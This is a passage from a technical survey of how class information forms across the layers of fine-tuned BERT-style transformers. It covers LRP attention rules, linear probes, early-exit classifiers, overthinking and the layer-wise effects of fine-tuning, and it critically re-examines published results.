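In transformers, attention causes larger losses of relevance because its weights depend on the input. The CP-LRP rules, from 2022, hold the attention weights fixed and send all relevance through the value vectors. The AttnLRP rules, from 2024, send half through the values and the other half through the attention weights to the queries and keys. Of the two, only AttnLRP can therefore credit a word such as "not" for changing where another token attends.

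To get from the attention weights to the logits $Z_i$ that the softmax receives, AttnLRP uses

$$R_{Z_i}=Z_i\left(R_{\alpha_i}-\alpha_i\sum_kR_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

If two tokens both have logits of 1, each has an attention weight of 0.5. If these weights have relevance 3 and 1, the formula gives 1 and −1. The total falls from 4 to 0, and it falls to 0 whenever all logits in a row are equal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as conserving relevance locally, but this step does not. In an ablation for *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, AttnLRP retained only 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP retained 0.82. AttnLRP still located objects better in a base-size vision transformer, so a method can locate objects better while decomposing the score less accurately.

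You et al. identify another problem with splitting relevance equally between two factors. The result depends on the order of multiplication. For $2\times3\times4=24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any of the three numbers to zero removes the full 24.

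In BERT-base fine-tuned on film reviews, relevance scores from CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, matched the effect of removing one word at a time better than AttnLRP's scores did. AttnLRP does better in tests that remove or insert many words. When the rule was changed one layer at a time, holding attention fixed helped most in the middle and late layers, several of which had flatter attention. AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in early layers. These differences show where each approximation works, so a late layer where fixed attention works better is not necessarily one where the class forms.

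Newer papers differ in the rules they use. *HiLRP* defaults to the CP-LRP rule, which treats attention weights as constants. *RelP* (2025), which searches for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, also treats them as constants. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) follows AttnLRP closely and rewrites LRP as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that the software records, so it does not need rules for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to word positions.

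LRP conserves relevance, which limits its use for comparing whole layers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) points out that the total contribution is the same at every layer, and stops the propagation at a chosen layer to compare the heads within it. A layer's total therefore means something different in LRP than in gradient methods.

| Method | Combination over layers | Total for one layer |
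|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Product | Support for the class, with no fixed relation to its score |
| Self-attention attribution | None, each layer separate | Change in output when the layer's attention is scaled from zero |
| AttCAT | Sum | Weighted gradient times state, with no fixed relation to the class score |
| Decoded Grad-CAM | None, one layer chosen | Depends on the gradient and on the decoder |
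| LRP | Passed down from layer to layer | The class score, apart from losses |

Under LRP, the classification token's share of a layer's relevance would measure routing depth for a particular class, provided that little relevance is lost during propagation. After layer 12, the classification token holds all of the relevance. In the relay model, it would still hold all of it after layer 9 but almost none after layer 8, where "good" would hold it instead. In the collecting model, it would hold nearly all of it from layer 1 upwards. If losses were as large as those of AttnLRP in the *HiLRP* test, a change in the share might come from the propagation rules rather than the model.

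## Reading the class from the token's state at each layer

To measure readable depth, researchers take the classification token's state after each layer, $h_0^{(l)}$, and try to predict the class from it. This is more direct than using gradients or relevance propagation, which work back from the final class score towards the input. The layer at which prediction succeeds depends on the classifier. Researchers can train a new one, apply the model's own classification head to the states from earlier layers, or build a classifier into every layer before fine-tuning.

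### Probes, the final head and exits

A linear probe computes the class scores from the frozen states of one layer as

$$s^{(l)}=P^{(l)}h_0^{(l)}+b^{(l)},$$

with a separate matrix $P^{(l)}$ and vector $b^{(l)}$ for each layer. If it predicts the class well for new inputs, the class is available in that state to anything that can compute a linear function. Whether a later layer makes use of it is a separate matter.

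Applying the final head early means computing $Wh_0^{(l)}$ with the matrix $W$ that fine-tuning fitted to layer 12. For example, a state with two entries might be $(0,\,2)$ for positive reviews and $(0,\,-2)$ for negative ones after layer 7, and layer 10 might then move the nonzero value to the first entry. If the head's rows are $(1,\,0)$ for "positive" and $(-1,\,0)$ for "negative", it gives both classes a score of 0 until layer 10, while a probe finds the class at layer 7. The head can't find the class earlier than a probe does, apart from errors in training the probe, because $W$ is one of the matrices that a linear probe could learn. The final head can therefore find the class later than a probe does, and in the layers between, the class is present in a form that doesn't fit the head.

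The head may fail on an earlier layer even if that layer is very similar to the last one. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, compared layers with centred kernel alignment, which does not change when all the states are rotated. A rotated copy of layer 12 would get a perfect score, but the head could fail on it completely. In their pretrained models, neighbouring layers were very similar except for the last two. A head fitted to layer 12 may therefore do poorly even one layer earlier.

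An exit is a classification head attached to an intermediate layer, so that easy inputs can skip the rest of the model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, put one after every layer and train the exits and the encoder together, with a loss that gives deeper exits more weight:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\sum_{l}l\,\mathcal L_l}{\sum_{l}l}.$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss has a term for the classification token's state only at the last layer. Here it has one for every layer, and layer 12 gets only 12/78, or 15%, of the total weight. These exits show how early the class can be read from the token's state when the model is trained to make that possible, which may be much earlier than in an ordinary classifier.

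*DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early-exit system for BERT, works differently. To protect the last layer's accuracy, it first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, then freezes it and trains the remaining exits on its states. For the study of depth, these exits are therefore equivalent to probes on an ordinary classifier.

### When the probe learns the task itself

The main objection to probes is that a strong one may perform a computation that the model has not. In the collecting model from the first section, the classification token receives "not" and "good" in layer 1 but doesn't combine them until layer 7. Suppose one entry of its state after layer 1 is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and another is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and +1 otherwise. The class is the product of the two entries. A linear probe can't get all four combinations right, so it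 would not find the class until layer 7. A probe with one hidden layer can learn the product and would find the class at layer 1.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn random labels. In the original version, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which a probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a probe with low selectivity does almost as well on random labels as on the real task. Dalvi and colleagues used linear probes partly because Hewitt and Liang had found them more selective.

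The classification token needs a different control, because random labels for whole sentences would not carry over to new sentences and every probe would score near chance. Each sentence could instead get a class randomly assigned to its first word, but a low score would be ambiguous because the token's state may no longer identify that word. Layer 0 provides a simpler check. The token's input embedding is the same for every sentence, so a probe on layer 0 that does better than always predicting the majority class must be using information from somewhere else.

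Description length measures how much effort the probe needs. Imagine sending the labels in blocks to someone who already has the states. Before each block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and a block costs fewer bits the more probability the probe gives to the correct labels. With $K$ classes and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

$$L=n_1\log_2K-\sum_{i\ge1}\log_2p_i\big(\text{labels of block } i+1\big),$$

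where $p_i$ comes from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. Two layers can reach the same final accuracy, one after 30 examples and the other after 3,000. The first has a much shorter description length, which suggests that the model has already done more of the work there.

Usable information makes the dependence on the probe explicit. For a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted probes, it is the reduction in the best achievable loss when the probe can see the state:

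$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2f(y)\big]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2f(y\mid h)\big].$$

If all four combinations in the example are equally common, the state after layer 1 has 1 bit of usable information about the class for a small neural network and 0 bits for a linear probe. Ordinary mutual information does not depend on the type of probe, and it is a poor guide to which layers make the class easier to read. All the states after one layer together determine all the states after the next, so their total mutual information with the class can never rise from one layer to the next. Usable information can rise because each layer may do part of the computation needed to extract the class.

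These replies make a probe's result easier to interpret, but they do not show that the class information a probe reads at a given layer affects the model's output. A selective linear probe with a short description length can still detect class information that the later layers do not use.

### Accuracy at each depth

Dalvi and colleagues probed the classification token after every layer of fine-tuned BERT-base and XLNet-base, a model of similar size with a different pretraining task. They counted a layer as sufficient if its probe kept 99% of the performance of a classifier that used all the layers at once. On the GLUE sentence tasks, only higher layers met this threshold, and XLNet's layers met it earlier than BERT's on average. No BERT layer met it on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only about 300 development examples, so a 1% margin is two or three examples.

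The 99% threshold also raises the estimate of the layer at which the class becomes readable. Xin and colleagues sent every development example to one exit at a time and plotted the results. BERT-base improved fairly steadily with depth, so its readable depth depends heavily on the threshold. RoBERTa-base stayed flat or got slightly worse for a few layers, then improved quickly and levelled off before BERT did, so its readable depth depends much less on the threshold. On SST-2, its first and last four layers added little. The last several layers of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large also brought little improvement.

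In normal use, an input leaves at the first exit whose output has an entropy below a chosen threshold, meaning that the exit is sufficiently confident. If $N_i$ inputs leave at layer $i$ of $n$, the share of computation saved is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i i\,N_i}{\sum_i n\,N_i}.$$

Xin and colleagues confirmed that the actual running time closely follows this formula, so a time saving can be converted into an average exit layer. The table shows this conversion for DeeBERT with BERT-base. The first four rows come from Xin and colleagues and the last three from *CascadeBERT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020).

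| SST-2: average layer | SST-2: accuracy | MNLI: average layer | MNLI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93.6% | 12 | 83.9% |
| 9.5 | 93.4% | 10.3 | 83.9% |
| 7.2 | 93.0% | 9.0 | 83.1% |
| 6.4 | 91.5% | 7.6 | 80.0% |
| 6.0 | 90.2% | 6.4 | 74.4% |
| 4.0 | 88.8% | 4.0 | 63.2% |
| 3.0 | 85.4% | 3.0 | 55.8% |

Each of these accuracies combines predictions from several layers, because confident inputs leave early and the others go deeper. But the average number of layers skipped limits how many inputs can leave by a given depth. In the third row, SST-2 inputs skip 4.8 layers on average, and none can skip more than 11, so at least 44% leave before layer 12. For MNLI, the minimum is 27%. An input that leaves by layer 6 skips at least six layers, so at most half of the MNLI inputs and 80% of the SST-2 inputs can have left by then.

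An exit's confidence is a poor sign that the class is settled, especially in early layers. Li and colleagues took pairs of inputs, one classified correctly and one wrongly, and measured how often the exit was less confident about the wrong one. DeeBERT's shallow exits did much worse on this test than separately trained models with the same number of layers. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) examined the first 12 of BERT-large's 24 layers on QNLI. The probability of the true class stayed near 0.5 in the first three layers. At layer 4, where it first rose, the exit was confidently wrong on about 12% of inputs, giving the true class a probability below 0.3.

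Zhou and colleagues replaced confidence with patience, so that an input exits once a set number of successive exits have repeated the same prediction. With a patience of 6, the earliest possible exit is layer 7, after seven identical predictions. On ALBERT-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT whose layers share one set of weights, this made inference 1.57 times faster across eight tasks. The speed-up implies that inputs used about seven and a half layers on average, so a large share must have exited at layer 7 with the same label since layer 1. Some of these labels may have been stable before the token's state held enough information to classify the input, because an early exit with little information may give most inputs the same default label, which matches the final label for some of them.

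*A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes other systems that combine the predictions of all earlier exits or compare the states of successive layers. The layer at which an input exits therefore depends on the exit rule as well as the token's state.

### Sentiment and inference between sentences

The two tasks in the table differ most at shallow depths. A random guess is right about half the time on SST-2 and a third of the time on MNLI. At an average depth of three layers, DeeBERT keeps 81% of the full model's advantage over guessing on SST-2, 64% on QNLI and only 44% on MNLI. In a sentiment task like SST-2, single words such as "dull" or "wonderful" often indicate the label. An inference task like MNLI requires comparing two sentences, and the classification token has to receive either the result of that comparison or enough content to make it.

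However, the low early accuracy on MNLI does not show that inference needs many layers. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models with only the first few layers of BERT-base and a classifier on top. The next table compares these smaller models with the two kinds of exit on MNLI. The exits trained with the model use the patience rule.

| Layers used | Exits on a frozen model | Exits trained with the model | First layers only, fine-tuned |
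|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 74.4% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| About 4 | 63.2% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| About 3 | 55.8% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

A three-layer model scores within 10 points of the full BERT-base. The first three layers of the ordinary 12-layer classifier could evidently do much more of the task than they do, but its training doesn't require the class to be readable there. The depth at which the class becomes readable therefore shows how one trained model spreads its work over the layers, not how many layers the task needs.

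The exit rules could explain part of the difference between the columns, but two results suggest that they don't explain all of it. Li and colleagues compared accuracy on the inputs that DeeBERT released at each layer, and the shortened models were still more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also tried the entropy rule on exits trained with the model and got 80.3% on MNLI's development set at a speed-up of 1.87, compared with 74.4% on the test set for DeeBERT's frozen exits. On SST-2, the same two approaches got 90.4% and 90.2% at speed-ups of 1.87 and 2.00. Training the exits with the model seems to make the class readable in earlier layers for natural language inference, but to make little difference for sentiment, where the class is already readable early.

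An early exit may do well on inference without comparing the two sentences, because in some examples in MNLI and in SNLI, a similar dataset, the wording of the second sentence alone gives away the label. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Schwartz, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) attached exits to layers 1, 5, 13 and 24 of BERT-large and compared their confidence with that of a classifier given only the second sentence. On MNLI, the rank correlation fell from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.30 at layer 24, while the correlation between the exits' confidence and human annotators' agreement on the label rose from 0.08 to 0.32. SNLI showed the same pattern. The early exits seem to rely more on these shortcuts, so above-chance accuracy in the first layers is weak evidence that the classification token already represents the relation between the sentences.

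The contrast between sentiment and inference also depends on the text. Schwartz and colleagues trained separate models that stop at layer 13 of BERT-large. These models were within 0.5% of the full model on AG News topics, but about 2% worse on IMDB's long film reviews and on SNLI. Longer documents slightly lowered the first exit's confidence on sentiment but raised it on topics. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a long review can contain conflicting opinions, while a long news article offers more clues to its topic. Each classifier takes as input a learned weighted sum of all the layers up to its own, so these results show what information is available across those layers, not only in the state at the last one.

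### Correct predictions that later layers overturn

An accuracy curve doesn't show how individual predictions change. Accuracy rises by two points if 2% of inputs change from wrong to right, and also if 5% do so while 3% change the other way. When later layers make a correct prediction wrong, researchers call it overthinking. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) defines overthinking in terms of performance, which may get worse at a later layer.

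On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, Zhou and colleagues report that ALBERT-base's error rate on the development set rose after layer 10, although the exits' predictions kept becoming more confident. Some pairs must have gone from being classified correctly to incorrectly, but the set has only about 400 pairs, so a handful could account for the rise.

On larger datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a patience of 6 or 7 and fell when more inputs went on to the last exit. At a patience of 6, ALBERT's accuracy on MNLI was 85.1%, compared with 84.6% for the ordinary model. With BERT-base, the same method lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's intermediate layers suit exits less well because pretraining never connected them to an output.

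Exiting early can improve accuracy even without overthinking, since several classifiers that agree may be more reliable than one. Zhou and colleagues show mathematically that a patience of four is enough to improve accuracy if the early exits are wrong 20% of the time and the last one 10%. Their proof multiplies the error rates of successive exits, which assumes that the errors are independent. But Xin and colleagues found that predictions from different layers are usually highly correlated, and that combining them did not significantly improve results.

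Schwartz and colleagues estimated the potential gain with an oracle that uses the true label to pick the earliest correct exit. It beat the standard BERT-large by 1.8 points on AG News and 6.9 points on MNLI, so the shallow exits correctly classify some inputs that the full model gets wrong. But the oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. BERT-large gets about 14% of MNLI wrong. If three shallow exits each picked one of the three classes independently at random, at least one would be right on 70% of those inputs, and the oracle would gain almost 10 points. The 6.9-point gain could therefore come from lucky guesses rather than from correct answers that form in early layers and are later lost.

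Later systems report small gains of the same kind. Bajpai and Hanawal train a second network to estimate how reliable each exit's confidence is, and adjust the exit threshold during use. Their version of BERT-large runs 1.85 times faster than the full model and scores 95.8% on SST-2 and 86.6% on MNLI, compared with the full model's 95.2% and 86.0%. They attribute such gains to overthinking. On SST-2's test set of about 1,800 sentences, however, 0.6 points is only about 11 sentences. Later layers seem to correct wrong predictions more often than they spoil right ones. BERT-large reaches 92% accuracy on QNLI, so if that figure applies to the inputs they examined, later layers must have corrected at least a third of the 12% that were confidently misclassified at layer 4.

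A proper measurement of overthinking would use probes on an ordinary fine-tuned model to count, for each layer, how many predictions change from right to wrong by the final layer and how many change from wrong to right. It should count a change from right to wrong only if the early prediction stays the same when the probe is retrained with a new random seed, since otherwise many of these early predictions will be guesses.

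### Whether the last state is enough

If layers 10 and 11 hold class information that layer 12 loses, a head that uses all three should do better. Behrendt and colleagues tested this in *MaxPoolBERT*. Their simplest version takes the classification token's last three states and keeps the largest value of each entry, so that $(0.2,\,-1)$, $(0.5,\,-0.3)$ and $(0.1,\,0.4)$ become $(0.5,\,0.4)$. The full version, described in the first section, pools every token and adds an attention step. The table lists the datasets in order of size and shows the change from plain BERT-base in points, averaged over three random seeds.

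| Task | Training examples | Classification token pooled | Full version | Standard deviation of plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (inference) | 634 | +0.46 | +5.63 | 5.86 |
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | −0.36 | +2.64 | 1.78 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | +1.23 | +3.52 | 2.42 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 5,750 | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0.32 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | +1.73 | +1.76 | 6.34 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | +0.07 | +0.19 | 0.20 |
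| QNLI (question and passage) | 105,000 | +0.19 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.20 |

Pooling the last three states of the classification token alone changes the score little, and never by more than 0.2 points with more than 10,000 examples. So the token's previous two states seem to add almost nothing to the last one. This is a weak test, because the model trains with the pooling in place and can adapt to it, and because taking the largest value can discard information as well as add it.

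Most of the full version's gains on small datasets are about as large as the spread between seeds. On MRPC, the gain of 3.52 points is less than twice its standard error of about 1.9. On WNLI, which has two classes, plain BERT scores 49.77%, no better than guessing. It has learnt nothing useful there, so a gain of 5.63 points is weak evidence that the head has recovered information from the encoder.

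The number of pooled layers makes little difference. On RTE, the full version scores 63.18% with only the last layer, 66.06% with the last three and 65.46% with all 12. MRPC shows the same pattern, and on CoLA the scores stay within 1.6 points. If the missing information were in layers 10 and 11, adding nine more layers should dilute it and lower the scores more than this. Pooling may instead make fine-tuning on little data slightly more stable, which would fit the slightly smaller spread between seeds on CoLA, MRPC and WNLI.

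A head can also learn which layers to read. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) train such a head on frozen text-generating decoders. These models have no classification token and are not fine-tuned for the task, so class information has no particular place to collect, and the results are only a comparison for encoders. The head summarises the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers. On the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling gets 92.29% on SST-2 and 69.18% on Emotion, which has several emotion classes. A version that learns a weight for every token and layer gets 94.42% and 84.58%, and one with full attention gets 95.39% and 87.68%. A fixed readout can easily miss much of the class information, particularly on the harder task.

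On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity, the learned weights for toxic prompts spread over layers 17 to 28. For harmless prompts, they concentrate on the last two layers, with a smaller share for the input embeddings. Meyoyan and Del Corro take the absence of a dominant layer as a sign that the information is distributed. But their formula rules out a dominant layer. It passes each layer's score through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, before a softmax over 29 sets of states. The largest possible weight for one layer is

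$$\frac{e}{e+28\,e^{-1}}\approx0.21 .$$

Even if a single layer holds everything the classifier needs, at least 79% of the weight must therefore go to the other layers. Like attention weights, these weights don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply.

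## Which layers fine-tuning changes and which the task needs

A probe shows which layers of a finished classifier contain information about the class. To see what fine-tuning contributed, researchers compare the classifier with the pretrained model it started from. In BERT, the top layers usually change most. This doesn't show that the task depends only on those layers, because a layer can be essential to the answer without changing during fine-tuning.

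Suppose that in the relay model, layer 3 learned during pretraining to pass "not" to "good", and fine-tuning changed only a head in layer 9, which learned to copy the result to the classification token. Comparing the pretrained and fine-tuned models would show no change below layer 9, but without layer 3, the fine-tuned model would classify "The film was not good" as positive.

Differences between hidden states can also build up with depth. Each state depends on all the weights below it, so changing layer 4's weights alters the states after layers 4 through 12. The states near the top could therefore differ most even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights by the same amount.

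### Comparing hidden states

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, made the early comparison that later work usually cites. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately for MNLI, SQuAD (marking the answer to a question in a passage), and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically). Only MNLI uses the classification token.

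They compared hidden states with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It does not compare a token's two states directly, because the same information could lie along different directions in the two models. Instead, it checks whether the same pairs of tokens are similar in both. For $n$ tokens, compute the cosine similarity of every pair in each model,

$$S_{ij}=\cos(h_i,h_j),\qquad S'_{ij}=\cos(h'_i,h'_j),$$

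where $h'$ is the state after fine-tuning. The score for a layer is the Pearson correlation between $S_{ij}$ and $S'_{ij}$ over all pairs with $i<j$. Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens, which gives about 12.5 million pairs. Rotating all the states of one model leaves the score unchanged.

The score can stay high even when fine-tuning makes a change that matters to the task. Suppose the pretrained similarities are 0.9 for "good" and "bad", 0.3 for "good" and "film", and 0.2 for "bad" and "film". If sentiment training lowers the similarity of "good" and "bad" to 0.4 and leaves the others alone, the model separates the two words far better, but the correlation between the pretrained and fine-tuned similarities is still 0.92.

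On sentences from Wikipedia, the layers nearest the input hardly changed for any task. The MNLI model changed least, and its second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the pretrained model. The SQuAD model stayed close to the pretrained one through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

The MNLI figure probably understates the change in actual use. When Merchant and colleagues gave the MNLI and SQuAD models text from the tasks they were fine-tuned on, the top layers differed from the pretrained model much more than on Wikipedia text. The sample is also mostly ordinary tokens, so it gives little direct information about the classification token. For MNLI, the loss does not depend on the ordinary tokens' states after layer 12, so any change there is a side effect of training.

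### Freezing and truncation

Similarity scores do not show whether a change matters to the task, so Merchant and colleagues also measured task performance in two experiments. In partial freezing, they kept the embeddings and the bottom $k$ layers at their pretrained values and trained only the layers above, which tests whether the frozen layers have to change. In truncation, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest to see whether the task needs the removed layers at all.

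| | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the full model | 83.3% accuracy | 89.2 F1 | 96.3% of links correct |
| States diverge from the pretrained model | Mainly in the top layers | After layer 7 | From layer 4 or 5 |
| Performance drops clearly when | Freezing reaches the last two layers | Three or fewer layers can change | Freezing reaches lower layers than in the other tasks |
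| Layers a truncated model needs for a comparable score | 3 | 5 | More than for the other tasks |

The number of layers MNLI needs in the truncation experiment depends on how close to the full model's score counts as comparable. Merchant and colleagues describe three layers as enough, but they write in a chart caption that scores approach the full model's by layer 6. Li and colleagues' shortened models, from the previous section, scored about nine points below the full BERT-base when they had three layers and four points below when they had six.

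Together, these results suggest that unchanged layers still contribute. With most of the lower layers frozen, a few trainable top layers come close to the full model's accuracy on MNLI. In Li and colleagues' test, a model with only three layers, all trainable, does clearly worse. The frozen layers were never trained on MNLI, but they seem to supply the layers above with something that three layers cannot easily learn from MNLI alone.

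In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) offer further evidence that the pretrained weights matter. They fine-tuned BERT-base from its pretrained weights and from random ones.

| Task | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| MNLI | 61.0% | 78.6% |
| QNLI | 49.5% | 84.4% |

This comparison replaces every layer, so it does not isolate the lower ones. The random models were also trained for only the usual three epochs (passes through the training data) and might have improved with more.

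Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the learned attention of one layer at a time by giving every token the same weight. Information still moved between tokens, but no head in that layer could focus on a particular word. On MNLI and QNLI, this lowered the score by at most 0.2 points. On RTE, disabling layer 1 raised the score by 3.2 points, or about nine examples. So no single layer's attention pattern seems essential, although other layers may compensate for the disabled one.

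Freezing and truncation experiments don't show where an ordinary 12-layer classifier computes the class, because they force training to fit everything specific to the labels into the upper layers when the lower ones are frozen, or into the lower layers when the upper ones are removed. Both kinds of model can do MNLI fairly well, so the task can be learned at quite different depths.

### Linguistic features and label clusters

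If fine-tuning mostly adapts the upper layers, the model should keep much of what it learned in pretraining. Merchant and colleagues tested this with small neural probes for grammar and meaning. The table gives the pretrained model's F1 score and the change in points after fine-tuning.

| Probe for | Pretrained | Random weights | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase types | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
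| Grammatical links | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Roles such as agent and object | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

The largest drop on any of Merchant and colleagues' eight probes was 2.9 points, and repeated fine-tuning runs differed by up to 0.7 points. The features therefore survive fine-tuning, though the classifier may not use them. Merchant and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models for such tasks relied on simple word patterns and often did not use syntax.

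Information can also survive fine-tuning in a form that probes trained on the pretrained model cannot read. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, trained probes on pretrained BERT's states to recognise a word's meaning in context, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. They then fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech. At layer 11, the original probes' score fell from 0.835 to 0.072, but new probes trained on the fine-tuned states scored 0.735, so most of the information was still there in a different arrangement.

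The old probes lost less after fine-tuning on SST-2 and MRPC, the paraphrase task. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks train the model only through the classification token, while part-of-speech labelling gives every word a target. That would also help explain why parsing changes more layers than MNLI.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, describe the rearrangement geometrically. Their method groups the states of labelled examples into clusters that each contain only one label and span regions that do not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the classes. They measure the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest gap a flat boundary can leave between them.

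One of their tasks, TREC-50, sorts questions into 50 types using the classification token. In the last layer of BERT-base, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from 162 to 51 and raised a probe's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4%. In the word-level tasks, the labels were already linearly separable in pretrained BERT-base, but fine-tuning pushed them further apart. Fine-tuning can therefore change a layer considerably even when a linear probe could already identify the class from it.

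The distances between labels seem to affect probe accuracy. For a task that labels the function of prepositions, fine-tuning on the task itself increased the distances for all 40 labels and raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech, which puts all prepositions in one class, reduced the distances for all 40 labels and lowered accuracy to 83.2%.

The labels moved much further in the upper layers. For part-of-speech labelling, a two-dimensional projection of the label centres' movements covers about 4 by 6 units in layer 2 and 25 by 20 in layer 12. The distances between labels in the upper layers still had a correlation above 0.5 with the pretrained distances, and Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning changes even these layers only slightly. That seems to understate the change, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. They had to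 leave out TREC-50 because its classes were not linearly separable, so the result does not cover the classification token.

### Attention before and after fine-tuning

Attention patterns also change most near the top. Kovaleva and colleagues flattened each head's attention matrix into a vector and computed the cosine similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions, averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task. The last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks, all except QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that these layers encode task-specific features. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the comparison using only the part of the attention weights that contributes to the output, and again found the largest change in the last two layers.

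In layer 12, however, only the classification token's row of each attention matrix can affect the predicted class, so with 40 tokens, 39 of the 40 rows compared are irrelevant to the prediction. Those rows change because all rows share the same query and key matrices and because the states from layer 11 have changed. A fairer comparison for layer 12 would use only the classification token's row.

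Kovaleva and colleagues examined this row after fine-tuning. The separator received the largest weight for most tasks, and punctuation did for STS-B, RTE and QNLI. The final layer's strongest attention therefore goes to tokens that carry little information about the class, although tokens with smaller weights could still contribute relevant content if their value vectors are longer.

The visual tool in DeRose and colleagues' *Attention Flows* also follows these smaller weights. It starts from the classification token in layer 12 and finds every token to which at least one head gives a weight above a user-set threshold. It then repeats the search from each of those tokens, one layer down at a time, and colours each link by whether it occurs in the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model or both.

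In one non-paraphrase pair from MRPC, the pretrained classification token depended on phrases that occur in both sentences, such as "triple crown", while the fine-tuned token depended on phrases that differ between them. This fits the two training tasks, since shared phrases help the model judge whether one passage follows another and differences help it reject a paraphrase. In examples from QNLI, the answer words drew on the question word in the fine-tuned model's lower layers, which looks like the relay model.

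These are selected examples, and *Attention Flows* gives no averages over a dataset. Its summary score for each word, like ordinary rollout, also gives more weight to late layers regardless of what the model has learned. The score counts the heads that attend to the word and halves the count for each layer below the top, so a head in layer 9 counts one eighth as much as a head in layer 12.

### Changing one token

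In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) compared two nearly identical inputs in one model, rather than comparing two models. They took a BERT fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews and replaced one token with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. For each of 500 reviews, they kept the five replacements that changed the input embeddings least, which mostly replaced punctuation marks and numbers. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the original and altered hidden states after every layer.

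The distance grew with depth and then fell at the last layer. Some growth is expected because the replacement changes only one input position and attention spreads the effect to the others. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which they say makes the last layer more like a task-specific classifier.

This is plausible for the classification token, because a final state that mainly represents "positive" or "negative" should change little when only a comma differs. But Conti and colleagues did not run the same test on a BERT without fine-tuning. If the distance also falls in that model, fine-tuning cannot be the main cause.

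Euclidean distance also depends on the length of the vectors. If the states have length 20 after layer 11, the replacement moves them by 4, and the last layer halves all vectors, the distance falls to 2 although the relative effect is the same. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) gives some reason to suspect such an effect. It traced tokens across the last layer by looking for the nearest matching state. Fine-tuning on MRPC or CoLA made the tracing much less reliable with Euclidean distance but hardly affected it with cosine similarity, which ignores length.

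So fine-tuning alters the last layer in a way that affects Euclidean distances, but the fall may reflect a change of scale rather than specialisation for the task. Repeating the test with relative distances, before and after fine-tuning and separately for the classification token, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) also found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. It compared average activations in BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on three datasets. The cosine similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layers and dropped markedly after layer 10, though the decline was more gradual for IMDb reviews than for news.

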